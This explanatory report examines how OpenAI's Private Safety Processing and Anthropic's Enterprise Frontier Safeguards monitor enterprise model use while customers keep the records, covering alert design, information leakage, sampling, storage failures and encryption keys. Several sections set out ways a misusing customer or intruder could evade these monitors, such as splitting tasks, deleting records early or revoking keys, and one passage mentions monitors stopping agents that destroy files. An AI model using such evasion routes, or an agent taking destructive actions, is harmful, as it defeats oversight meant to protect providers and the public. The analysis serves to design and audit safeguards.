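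OpenAI's alerts about such agents show how little a signal can contain, though Private Safety Processing (PSP) may use a different format. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, each alert has one of four categories: potentially unintended data transfer, potentially unintended data access, potentially unintended destructive activity, or "other". It also gives the time, the model, reference codes for the request and response, and whether OpenAI registered a block. A "reason" field describes the problem, but OpenAI bases the wording on the category and leaves the field empty for zero data retention (ZDR) requests. If the monitoring software could write the reason freely, it might include a file name or a person's name, and the signal would become a summary.

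### What the customer and the provider receive

Under PSP, OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to enforce its rules, but its staff cannot read the content even after a flag. In CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia describes this as the customer holding the case and OpenAI holding the alert. OpenAI's August preview does not list what a full alert contains.

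Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer receives an alert file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The file contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec reports that security teams can fetch it from their own cloud storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that collects their other security alerts. To find out what someone typed, they have to look in the customer's own records.

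Anthropic announced that flags "go directly to the customer", but did not specify whether it also receives a copy, a category, a count of cases or nothing. Pogorelec's account of the public beta does not specify this either. Anthropic's ZDR terms already let it keep the results of its single-request classifiers, and EFS adds to those checks, so Anthropic can probably still see how often they flag an EFS customer. But it may not learn about the patterns that only EFS detects.

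It is also somewhat unclear whether Anthropic's staff can ever read the content behind a flag. Pogorelec reports that they cannot, but in the September announcement, customers had to turn on fully automated review. A banking group that helped with the design described it as defining "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Customers should ask Anthropic what those conditions are, or ask Amazon if they use Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon operates the safeguards.

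### Five bits, and what they leave out

Suppose a provider uses eight categories and four severities, which makes 32 possible alerts. The most information that a choice among 32 can carry is

log2(32) = 5 bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 70-character prompt takes up 560 bits, and the OpenAI embedding discussed earlier takes up about 49,000. Nobody can reconstruct a prompt from five bits.

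But the five bits cover only the alert's label. The occurrence and time of the alert also reveal information. If one customer in 1,000 sets off an alert in a given month, learning that a particular customer did so provides log2(1000), or about 10 bits, before anyone reads the label. Recording the time to the second adds about 21 bits, since a 30-day period has about 2.6 million seconds.

The provider also knows whose account set off the alert, which can turn a vague label into a trade secret. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 drug companies are secretly developing a vaccine against a dangerous pathogen. This work sets off a severe biological alert at 30% of them, and other work does so at 0.1% of the remaining companies. The provider then sees about 30 alerts from companies with a secret project and 10 from companies without one. Before the alert, an employee of the provider would have put the chance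 that a given company had such a project at 1%. After it, the chance is 75%. (The figures are invented, but any category that is rare among customers in general and common in one kind of work has this effect.)

Repeated alerts reveal more than a single one. Twenty alerts can carry up to 100 bits in their labels alone, though usually less because alerts about the same work resemble one another. Their dates may reveal more than their labels. If a company's biological alerts begin in March, become more severe in May and stop in June, an observer can guess when the project started and ended.

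A limit on bits also doesn't restrict what the categories can be. Whoever defines them decides what the system checks about every customer. A provider could replace the category "fraud" with "contact with journalists" and the signal would still carry at most five bits. It could also change the categories every week. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a narrow signal limits how quickly a provider can learn about a customer but doesn't restrict which facts it can learn.

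Customers therefore need to know what the categories cover and when they change. Soon after OpenAI's preview in August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had disclosed its criteria for a "cyberattack" or for "unsafe" use, or published an independent audit of its design. Disclosing detailed criteria would help attackers avoid detection, but the companies could publish a definition of each category and announce new ones without disclosing the thresholds.

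### Why differential privacy cannot support the alarm

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about any one person by adding random noise. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Here the "person" is a customer. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ only in one customer's records, and let *M* be a calculation that includes random noise. *M* is differentially private if, for every set of results *S*,

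P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 0.1, changing one customer's records can make a result at most about 11% more likely.

This works well for statistics. If 500 customers had a cyber alert last month, a provider could add noise that typically changes the total by one or two and publish the result. Readers would learn how common such alerts are, but could not tell with any confidence whether a particular bank was among the 500.

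An alarm about the bank, on the other hand, is useful only if it depends heavily on the bank's own records. Let *d* be the chance of an alarm if the bank is misusing the model, and *f* the chance if it is not. Differential privacy requires

d ≤ e^ε × f and 1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − d).

With ε = 1, a system that accuses 1% of innocent customers can catch at most 2.7% of guilty ones. To catch 90% of guilty customers, it would have to accuse at least 73% of innocent ones. A system that catches 90% of guilty customers and accuses 0.1% of innocent ones needs an ε of at least 6.8. One customer's records could then make an alarm 900 times as likely, so the privacy guarantee would offer very little protection.

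A provider could protect individual requests instead of whole customers. With ε = 0.1 for each request, one strange question would hardly affect the chance of an alarm, but 100 requests could change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The detector could still catch a long campaign, and no alarm would reveal much about any single request. But this would do little to protect the vaccine company, whose legitimate work might produce hundreds of alarming requests.

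### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would look for known child sexual abuse images among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The system was meant to reveal nothing about a user until the evidence was strong. Apple's technical documents described the following steps.

1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo that stays the same after small changes, such as resizing. It compares this with a disguised list of fingerprints from child safety organisations, using a form of private set intersection. The phone does not learn whether the photo matches.
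2. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains a low-resolution copy of the photo and one share of a key. Apple's server can extract the share only if the photo matches the list.
3. The server needs 30 shares to work out the key. With fewer, it cannot see any of the copies. Phones also send occasional dummy vouchers, so that Apple cannot tell exactly how many real matches an account has.
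4. Once an account has 30 matches, Apple can view the low-resolution copies of the matching photos, but not of the others. If a reviewer confirms that they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The user can appeal.

The third step uses secret sharing. Suppose the threshold is two instead of 30, and the key is 5. The phone secretly chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and each share is a point on that line. One share, such as (1, 8), reveals nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. A second share, such as (4, 17), determines the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a more complicated curve that takes 30 points to determine.

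The threshold also protected against mistakes. Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million harmless photos, but set the threshold using a more cautious assumption of one in a million. At that rate, a library of a million harmless photos would produce about one false match, far below the threshold of 30. Apple aimed to flag fewer than one innocent account in a trillion each year.

That calculation covered only accidental matches. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprint software from Apple's operating system and created unrelated images with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that its server would run a second, secret check before any person saw a photo.

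Apple never overcame another objection, that someone could widen the list. The system would have worked equally well on political leaflets or religious images, and users could not have checked for such additions because the list was disguised. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple promised to refuse any government demand for additions, and to use only fingerprints supplied by child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. Critics replied that a government could pass a law overriding a company's promise.

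Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. In 2023 Apple's director of user privacy and child safety defended the decision by arguing, much as critics had, that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

The objection is stronger against AI monitoring in one respect. Apple's list contained specific known images, so child safety organisations could at least have checked it. A classifier for "cyber misuse" has no such list, and a provider can widen the category by retraining the classifier or rewriting its instructions. But Apple wanted to run the check on people's own phones, while a business that buys access to a model already sends its text to a provider's servers, under a contract it can negotiate or decline.

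The designs also differ in what happens after an alert. Apple's reviewers would have seen the matching photos before Apple disabled an account. Under PSP, OpenAI's staff see no content, however severe the alert. This protects customers' privacy better but leaves OpenAI unable to verify the alert.

### From an alert to a decision

Suppose the bank in the earlier example has hired licensed testers to break into its network, and their work sets off a severe cyber alert. OpenAI sees only "cyber, severe", so it cannot check whether the testing was authorized. The bank's security team can look up the requests in its own records, see that they came from the testers' account, and compare them with the contract. If the testers stayed within the agreed systems and dates, the team can close the case in an hour or so.

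The bank can investigate only if it has kept good records. PSP's records expire after 30 days, so the team has to copy anything it may need later. OpenAI warns in its documentation that misalignment alerts do not provide a complete audit history, and advises customers to preserve the request codes and the record of what the agent did. Gogia similarly does not consider PSP a forensic record, and he thinks ZDR moves the work of investigation to the customer.

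An alert can also come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can stop an agent's conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, which may have deleted files before the monitor reacts, and stopping the conversation does not restore them. If the alarm was false, the customer still loses the work in progress, because the API offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

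If OpenAI acts against a customer over a PSP alert, the customer can appeal and choose what information to share. The August preview sets no deadline for a decision and names no independent reviewer. The bank may only need to share its testing contract. A law firm that had used a model to analyse a client's hacking case would have a harder choice, because the text that would clear it may be privileged. The firm would have to give up some of the confidentiality it wanted from ZDR to correct the provider's mistake.

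OpenAI has to decide how far to trust what it receives, because a dishonest customer could leave out or edit the worst requests. OpenAI's index of the PSP records could help it notice a missing record, and a stored fingerprint of each record would reveal edits. Neither would prove that the testing contract is genuine, so OpenAI would have to ask the bank's clients or the testing firm.

Even a successful appeal may not undo everything, since OpenAI cannot unblock a user's safety identifier.

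Whether a provider can fairly suspend a customer on a category alone depends on how long and how broad the suspension is. Some misuse is so fast and dangerous that waiting for an investigation would be reckless, and pausing one API key for a few hours does most customers little harm. Closing a hospital's entire account could do much more. In the worked example of a running score, at least two-thirds of alarms were false at the lower threshold, and a licensed tester's alerts can look the same as an intruder's. A category and a severity can justify a short, narrow block and a request for an explanation, but not a permanent ban unless the customer fails to give a credible answer.

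Amazon follows roughly this order on Bedrock. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, after detecting a potential violation, Amazon may email the customer to ask how it uses the service, and may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not respond. The email goes to the address on the account. If that address belongs to a former employee, an innocent company could lose access without knowing that Amazon had contacted it.

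### An employee, a thief or the customer itself

The best recipient for an alert depends on who is misusing the model, which the detector often can't determine.

| Who is misusing the model | If only the customer gets the alert | If the provider also gets a category and severity |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | The employer can identify and stop the person | The provider may penalise the whole company |
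| A thief with a stolen key | The customer can cancel the key once someone reads the alert | The provider can act at once but may suspect the victim |
| The customer itself | The wrongdoer learns of the detection and nobody else does | The provider can act, but on thin evidence |

An employer is usually in a good position to deal with a rogue employee because it knows who used which login, can ask a manager what the person was supposed to be doing, and can revoke that person's access without affecting anyone else. Many large companies already monitor for this kind of risk, and those that Anthropic consulted wanted their own staff to do the reviewing, since they are already trained and cleared to see the material.

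Sending the alert only to the customer has two weaknesses. The employee misusing the API may be the one who reads the alerts, especially in a small company, so at least two people should receive them. The employer may also prefer to hide a serious case. If it quietly dismisses someone who was trying to develop a biological weapon, that person can open an account with another provider, and the original provider has nothing to pass on to the authorities or to other providers.

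Customer alerts are even better suited to stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and wants the misuse to stop. The customer can recognise work that none of its staff would do and cancel the key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes credential theft as the case that makes the design worth understanding. EFS checks for signs of stolen credentials, among other things.

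The main weakness is slow response. Help Net Security notes that the customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 6 a.m. on Monday, a thief sending one request a second will have sent another 216,000 requests. A customer can reduce this risk by having its software cancel a key automatically after a severe alert. A provider that received the alert could also suspend the key immediately, but it should treat the account's owner as a possible victim.

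The thief must not be able to read or delete the alerts. OpenAI requires a separate permission to retrieve misalignment alerts, so a stolen key without that permission can't retrieve them. An intruder who takes over the customer's whole cloud account is a greater danger under EFS, because the Safety Cases are stored there. Customers can guard against this by copying each case to a system outside that account as soon as it arrives.

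### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts only to the customer fails when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The Chinese studio that used Claude to write messages for invented dating personas was running a business based on deception, so its managers would have had no reason to act on a Safety Case. An alert could even help such a customer change its methods or move to another provider before anyone intervened.

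This should be uncommon under EFS, because Anthropic offers it only to eligible organisations, and a global bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. But approval can fail, as it did with the state-linked users who abused ZDR. Single-request safeguards would still stop a dishonest customer from asking for ransomware outright, but not from splitting the work into harmless-looking requests. EFS is designed to detect that splitting, but if Anthropic receives nothing from EFS, the only party alerted is the customer responsible.

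PSP avoids this outcome by sending OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, so OpenAI can suspend the customer or ask it for an explanation. But every honest customer also discloses this information about its own alerts, which may reveal the vaccine company's secret.

A provider could limit what it learns by having the system notify the customer first. If the customer explained the alert within, say, three days, the provider would learn nothing. Otherwise, it would receive the category and severity. A dishonest customer would give a false explanation for every alert, so the system would also need to notify the provider when similar alerts continued. A threshold like Apple's would also limit what the provider learns, because it could not read any alerts until a certain number had accumulated. Both arrangements give a wrongdoer more time, so they are unsuitable for the most severe categories.

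The monitoring system could cut off an account automatically after a severe pattern, without telling the provider's staff what the customer had done. OpenAI's misalignment monitor already stops some conversations automatically. The staff would still notice that the account had stopped sending requests, and could guess why. A customer cut off by mistake would be worse off than under PSP, because nobody at the provider would know enough to correct the error.

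An independent reviewer could read the content for the provider and report only whether the alert was justified. This option is closest to Apple's plan, except that Apple would have used its own staff, and it would give both sides better evidence than a category. But Anthropic's customers objected to retention partly because each additional company that handles their data means new contracts and notices to their own clients. A reviewer would be another such company, though it would need access only after a severe alert. Even then, some material, such as privileged legal files, might be off limits.

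The provider's contract could also require a customer to produce the relevant records after a severe alert or lose access. A criminal enterprise would probably refuse and be cut off, which is the right result. But a law firm that is legally barred from showing the records would also be cut off, unless the contract let it show in some other way that its use was legitimate.

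## Keeping the records in the customer's own cloud

A customer can show its records after an alert only if someone has kept them. Under zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing (PSP), and under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer keeps them in cloud storage that it rents, where the provider's software reads them.

### What custody means

Custody is control over where records are stored, who may read them and when they are deleted. It is separate from ownership, access (the ability to read a record at a given moment) and retention (how long a record exists). For example, when a bank's prompts go into OpenAI's ordinary 30-day log, the bank owns the text but OpenAI has custody, because it chose the storage, the readers and the deletion date. If the bank instead keeps the same records in its own cloud storage for 30 days and lets OpenAI's software read them there,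 custody moves to the bank, while ownership, access and retention stay the same.

Two parties can also share custody. Under ZDR with PSP, the customer picks the storage account, but OpenAI sets the earliest deletion date. EFS customers control an account on a cloud company's machines, so Bonifacic's description of them as keeping prompts and responses "on their own servers" is only loosely true.

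Who holds the records affects who receives a legal demand for them. A litigant who wants records from OpenAI's log can ask a court to order OpenAI to preserve them, as The New York Times did. If the only copy is in the storage of a customer, such as a bank, the litigant would normally have to go to the bank, which could contest the demand itself.

The customer that stores the records may not be the party whose secrets are in them. In the contract-review example, the provider's customer is the software company, so the lawyers' contracts would go into the software company's storage. A software company that used to keep nothing might then hold a month of contracts from every law firm it serves. Anthropic said in September that it was working to support third-party products whose users are themselves eligible for EFS, which might let each law firm that qualifies hold its own records.

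### How records move under ZDR with PSP

OpenAI requires customers who use this arrangement to set up storage that they control and to meet further technical and operational requirements. The details in steps 1 and 3 come from Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide.

1. The customer sets up storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. Its deletion rules must leave PSP's records alone for 30 days.

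2. A request arrives and the model answers it. OpenAI's automated systems check the request on its own, as they do for other ZDR customers.

3. If a classifier refers the request or a sampling rule selects it, PSP writes an encrypted record to that storage, and OpenAI keeps only its index entry and storage reference. PSP makes no record of other requests.

4. Automated systems later read related records together. To find them, the index presumably has to include at least the account and the time.

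5. If the records form a harmful pattern, the system raises an alert.

OpenAI's documentation for one endpoint supports the third step. OpenAI states there that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review under Private Retention with PSP, the variant that keeps records on OpenAI's infrastructure. The rule for choosing what to retain is therefore probably similar wherever the records are stored.

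In its August statement, OpenAI also described a version in which it provides the storage and the customer controls the encryption keys. Convective reported at the end of September that OpenAI was still developing this option. The records would sit on OpenAI's machines, so the customer would have less custody of them and would rely almost entirely on the keys for protection.

### How records move under EFS

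Anthropic now calls its older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". The main difference from OpenAI's design is that EFS appears to store all the traffic it monitors instead of a selection.

1. The organisation applies. According to the request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, completing it does not guarantee access. An accepted customer sets up its storage, decides who may read it, and turns on audit logging, which records each access. EFS ZDR applies only once this setup takes effect.

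2. Claude answers a request, and the existing single-request checks run.

3. The system sends a record, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", to the customer's storage. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once they have transferred the data. Until then a copy must exist on their side, and Anthropic's API documentation sets no limit on how long the transfer may take.

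4. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. With a 30-day window, the software would drop the records of 1 March as it added those of 31 March. It could connect a request on 3 March with one on 20 March, but not with one on 10 April.

5. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case for the customer.

The retention period is not entirely certain. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, reported before the launch that the 30-day requirement would remain. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be right if 30 days is the minimum and customers may keep records longer.

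The cloud company runs the analysis on Amazon Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude. Amazon also hosts a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the data processor. Different companies may therefore read two customers' records even when those records are in the same Amazon data centre.

In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer could choose only some of them. None of them changes the model's behaviour, price or rate limits. In the current documentation, human review is still a separate setting. For example, Anthropic's batch service rejects new jobs under EFS ZDR or when a customer has turned off "Anthropic Human Review".

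Customers lose some features. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents does not work under EFS ZDR, and a customer-managed key turns off structured outputs with Covered Models. Other features still work but fall outside the arrangement. For example, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through the Files API until someone deletes them or they expire. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a company could use EFS and still leave a lot of content with Anthropic.

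### Who helped to design EFS

Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as globally systemically important. Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa took part, as did the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

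EFS is designed around what these companies know their regulators, auditors and clients will accept. It lets them keep the records in cloud accounts they already have instead of adding another company that holds their data. In its endorsement, Wells Fargo praises logs kept "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

The endorsements don't show how well EFS detects misuse. Anthropic published more than a dozen of them on 1 September, almost three months before the public beta, and Stripe, Rogo and Cognition all wrote about what EFS *will* let them do. Some of the praise is also imprecise. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, wrote that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side", but its prompts have to reach a model that Anthropic or a cloud company runs.

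To test detection, someone would have to plant staged campaigns in ordinary traffic and count how many EFS caught and how many innocent sequences it flagged. Anthropic's announcement contains no such figures, and they are missing for PSP too. A large customer could run the test itself by having its security testers split a task across 20 staff accounts and seeing whether a Safety Case appeared. In CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says verification is the hard part of such a system.

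### The two systems compared

| | ZDR with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic stored | Requests that a classifier refers, plus a sample | Apparently all monitored traffic |
| Place | Customer's Amazon S3 or Azure storage | Customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage |
| Duration | 30 days, which the customer may not shorten | A rolling window, probably of 30 days |
| What the provider keeps | An index and storage references | No copies of content after transfer, with exceptions for flagged data |
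| Reader | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
| Availability | Phased roll-out to approved API customers since 22 September | Public beta for eligible organisations since late November |
| Cost | Customer provides the storage | Free from Anthropic, but the cloud company charges for storage, reads, writes and outgoing data |

Anthropic's September announcement also listed Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage for EFS, but Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for using AI models, is still to come.

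The cloud bill depends heavily on how often the software reads the records. Suppose a company sends a million requests a day and each record takes up 20 kilobytes, so a 30-day window holds 600 gigabytes. The prices that follow are invented. A month's storage costs $12 at 2 cents per gigabyte, and 30 million writes cost $150 at half a cent per thousand. If the cloud company charges 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its network, reading each record once adds $54, while rereading the whole window every day adds $1,620 over the month. The customer pays this bill, but the company running the analysis presumably decides how often to read. If the analysis runs inside the same cloud, as on Bedrock, the charge for outgoing data may not apply.

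### What sampling misses

PSP's selective storage is better for privacy than EFS's approach. A thief who copied a PSP customer's storage would get a fraction of that customer's conversations, rather than the nearly complete month of them that EFS storage could hold. But selective storage weakens detection more than the share of stored traffic suggests, because a detector that connects requests needs several related ones to be stored.

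Suppose PSP stores each request with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that it stores both of two particular requests is *s*², and the chance that it stores all *k* parts of a divided task is

s^k.

Aleah Houze gives the example of one question about a software weakness and a later one about remote access. If both look ordinary and PSP stores 2% of ordinary requests, it has a 1 in 2,500 chance of storing both. It would have to store about 71% of all traffic to raise that chance to 50%.

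PSP is likely to store more requests from a longer campaign. At the same 2% rate, the chance that it stores at least two is about 6% for a campaign of 20 requests, 60% for 100, and 91% for 200. Two stored requests may still not reveal the campaign's purpose.

These figures are pessimistic if a classifier finds even one part of the task suspicious. PSP would then almost certainly store that part, and OpenAI could respond by storing more of the account's later requests, though Convective's summary does not mention this. Storing more later requests cannot recover earlier ones that PSP did not select, because OpenAI has already deleted them.

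It also matters whether the rule samples accounts or requests. If PSP selected 2% of accounts and stored everything from them for a month, it would use about as much storage as if it selected 2% of requests. It would have both of Houze's questions 2% of the time, 50 times as often as if it sampled requests, provided both came from one account. The other 98% of accounts would contribute only what a classifier referred. OpenAI could choose new accounts each month so that no customer's staff could count on being outside the sample.

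Random sampling instead lets automated reviewers estimate how much misuse the classifiers miss, by comparing sampled requests with referred ones. If they find three harmful requests in a 1% sample, the full traffic probably contains about 300, but the true number could easily be half or twice that because three is such a small count.

EFS avoids the selection problem if it really stores all monitored traffic. It doesn't have to assess whether the first question matters until the second arrives. Its software still has to choose which of a month's records to read together, but it can correct a wrong choice later because the text has been kept.

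### When customer-held storage fails

When a provider keeps its log in the customer's cloud account rather than in storage it controls, its misuse detector depends on an account that somebody else can change, by accident or on purpose.

**The customer deletes records early.** An administrator might apply the company's usual seven-day deletion rule to the wrong storage area. If an intruder takes one step every five days, shortening the window from 30 days to seven reduces the number of steps on record at a time from six to one or two. Under PSP, OpenAI could notice the gap from its index but could not recover the text. Cloud companies offer retention locks that stop even an account's owner from deleting a record before a set date. A lock would prevent this failure, but the customer would give up some control over its records.

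**The customer withdraws permission.** The customer can change the storage permissions or disable an encryption key, which leaves the records intact but stops the software from reading them. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, which covers data that Anthropic itself stores, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data about an hour after a customer disables its key, and cannot recover the data at all if the customer deletes the key. If disabling a key works as quickly on EFS records, a customer could stop the monitor from reading them in about an hour.

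The provider could stop serving the model until the customer restores the permission, as Anthropic already refuses Claude Fable 5 to organisations without the right retention settings. If the provider did this immediately, a mistake in a hospital's access policy would take down the hospital's software, so a provider would probably allow a grace period. A dishonest customer could then misuse the model during the grace period, unless the provider counted the interruptions.

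**The system cannot write a record.** A fault at the cloud company might make the customer's storage unreachable for an hour. The provider can discard that hour's records and lose the evidence, hold the records itself until the storage comes back, or refuse requests. Holding the records means retaining content, however briefly, and refusing requests means the customer can't use the model whenever its storage is down.

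Palo Alto Networks' *Set Up Cloud Storage on AWS to Save Evidence* describes a comparable security tool, which scans a company's files for sensitive data and saves the matching files to the company's own storage. If the connection to that storage fails, the tool never saves the files it scans in the meantime, although short extracts survive. It emails a warning every 48 hours until someone restores the connection. That loss is tolerable for a tool that mostly catches careless employees, but an attacker who could cause the disconnection would have a reliable way to leave no record. For the most capable models, a better rule might be for the provider to hold encrypted records for a few hours when the connection fails, delete them on a fixed schedule, and refuse further requests after that. The provider would have to disclose the holding period as an exception to zero data retention (ZDR).

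**The storage is slow to return records.** Cloud companies can limit how many reads an account makes per second, and a customer might set a low limit to control its bill. This need not delay the model's replies, because the review of related requests can run separately, but it does delay the alarm. If the software takes 12 hours to work through a backlog, a thief who needs an afternoon will have finished before the alarm is raised. The provider could shorten the delay for suspicious accounts by using the scores from its single-request checks to decide which records to read first.

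**An outsider gets into the storage.** Encryption protects the text if the intruder gets the files but not access to the decryption key. An intruder with administrator rights over the customer's whole cloud account may have both. That intruder could also use the customer's API key to attack someone else and then delete the evidence. The customer can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate cloud account with different administrators and by using a retention lock.

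The provider's right to read the records gives attackers another target. An ordinary log keeps many customers' records together, so one break-in could expose them all. Separate storage accounts remove that single store, but if the provider's software reads every account with the same set of credentials, anyone who steals those credentials could in principle read every account too. How much the thief could decrypt depends on the customers' keys and on the hardware that runs the software.

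### Is "zero retention" a misnomer?

Critics object that none of this is zero data retention (ZDR). Popular AI argued that Anthropic's plan did not restore ZDR because a compulsory copy still exists, wherever it is kept. MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* points out that Anthropic still reads the data, even though companies store it themselves.

Anthropic's definitions support the objection. Anthropic explains that under EFS ZDR, unlike Legacy ZDR, "not stored" means not stored *by Anthropic*. A complete copy can therefore exist for weeks, provided that someone else holds it. To stay in the arrangement, the customer must also keep that copy readable by the company that runs the safeguards.

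A defender of EFS can reply that the customer sees every access and can end it. The customer sets the access policy and has an audit log from its own cloud account, whereas with an ordinary log at the provider, it would have to trust what the provider reports about its own staff and software. If the software read a year-old folder that had nothing to do with Claude, the bank's security team could find out and revoke the software's permission.

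This is a real improvement, but the audit log shows only when the software read each record. It doesn't show what the software computed from the text, or whether the provider kept any of the result, such as a summary or an embedding. The log also doesn't cover the original request, when the provider's machines held the same text in order to answer it. On Bedrock, Amazon supplies the storage and the audit log and also runs the software that reads the records, so the log gives the customer less independent evidence than it would if another company ran that software.

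A customer can revoke access to its records at any time, but it should then expect to lose the models that require monitoring. That makes revoking access hard for a bank that has built its fraud checks on Claude Fable 5.2. Revoking access also stops only future reads, so the customer can't take back information the software has already gathered.

Under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", Anthropic states in its documentation that it may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated trust and safety systems flag a chat or session, even for organisations with ZDR. This clause is harder to reconcile with either meaning of "zero". It doesn't mention EFS by name. If it applies there, Anthropic could keep the most sensitive conversations for about 24 times as long as the customer has to keep them, and Pogorelec's report that the company keeps no copies after transfer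 would not hold for flagged conversations. A customer should have Anthropic state in the contract whether a flag from EFS, or from a single-request check on EFS traffic, allows Anthropic to keep the text.

The critics are right that "zero data retention" is a misleading name. "Customer-held retention" would describe both EFS and the stored part of ZDR with PSP more accurately, and a compliance officer who read it would know to look for the records. The name matters more to a bank's clients than to a bank that negotiated the details. The clients may see only the words "zero data retention" in a supplier's privacy notice and conclude that no copy exists.

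## Customer-held keys and protected hardware

No matter who stores the records, the provider's software has to decrypt them before a classifier can judge whether they belong to the same attack. Anyone who controls the machine while the text is decrypted may be able to read it too.

TLS protects data in transit and AES-256 protects it at rest, but neither protects data in use, because memory normally holds text in readable form while a program works on it. The attacker who took over a server at Phala could read requests this way.

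Encryption at rest is usually automatic. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* calls it "transparent", meaning that the service manages encryption and access, and the customer doesn't have to change any code. But this also means that any program with permission to open a record gets the text already decrypted.

### How a customer-managed key works

By default, the provider holds the encryption keys. With a customer-managed key, the customer holds the key that the others depend on. OpenAI's version, Enterprise Key Management (EKM), works with keys held in Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's or Oracle's cloud. It uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. For a bank, the steps OpenAI describes would go as follows.

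1. The bank creates a master key in its cloud company's key service, and gives OpenAI permission to have that service encrypt and decrypt things with it. The master key itself never enters OpenAI's systems.
2. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the bank's content with it.
3. OpenAI sends the data key to the bank's key service, which returns an encrypted copy. OpenAI stores this copy next to the content.
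4. To read the content later, OpenAI sends the encrypted copy back. The key service decrypts it and returns the data key, and OpenAI uses that to decrypt the content.

At the end of step 4, OpenAI's software has readable text but has never received the master key. The arrangement protects the bank if someone steals OpenAI's stored data, and it lets the bank revoke OpenAI's access. It does not protect the bank from a person who controls the OpenAI software that is allowed to request decryption.

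The bank's key service can log each request, but the log is a poor record of what OpenAI read. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains that OpenAI keeps data keys in memory for speed and checks them with the customer's key service about once an hour, so customers should expect far fewer key requests than messages. One log entry might therefore cover one record or ten thousand. The FAQ gives two figures for how often OpenAI replaces the data key it uses for new content, every 24 hours in one answer and about every 60 minutes in another. Less frequent replacement would let a thief who obtained one data key read more data, because the thief could read everything OpenAI had encrypted with that key.

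### A record that needs two keys

Convective reports that if a customer has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's own key is not enough to decrypt a Private Safety Processing (PSP) record. Providers commonly do this by encrypting the data key twice, first with their own key and then with the customer's. The customer's key service has to remove the outer layer before the provider can remove the inner one, so a thief needs both keys. OpenAI may use a different method.

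If every reader needed both keys, the bank could not open its own records to investigate an alert. OpenAI handles this with a separate "PSP recovery" key pair. The public half encrypts data that only the private half can decrypt, and OpenAI reads only the public half. Presumably PSP uses the public half to make an extra encrypted copy of each data key, which the bank can open without OpenAI's help.

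A bank should test whether its staff can decrypt data before they need to, because OpenAI's validation check does not confirm this. The check only compares the registered public key with the copy OpenAI has stored, so a bank that had lost its private key could pass every month and not discover the loss until a severe alert.

The two-key rule is also weaker in daily use than it sounds. The automated reviewer has to open records at any hour, so the bank's key service must grant its requests without a person approving each one. The rule stops a thief who has only OpenAI's key, but it does little against someone who takes over the OpenAI system that has the bank's standing permission to open records.

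### What withdrawing a key does and does not undo

OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle* distinguishes rotating a key from revoking it. Rotation creates new key material for new data and leaves old data readable, so it does not reduce OpenAI's access. Revocation makes the old data unreadable. A customer can revoke a key by removing OpenAI's access to it or the permission to encrypt and decrypt. An Amazon customer can also revoke a key by accident, by pointing its registered alias at a different key and thinking that this rotates it.

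Revocation usually takes effect within an hour, once the data keys in OpenAI's memory expire. An intruder reading 100 records a second through OpenAI's software could read another 360,000 in the hour after the bank revoked its key, if the data keys for those records were already in memory.

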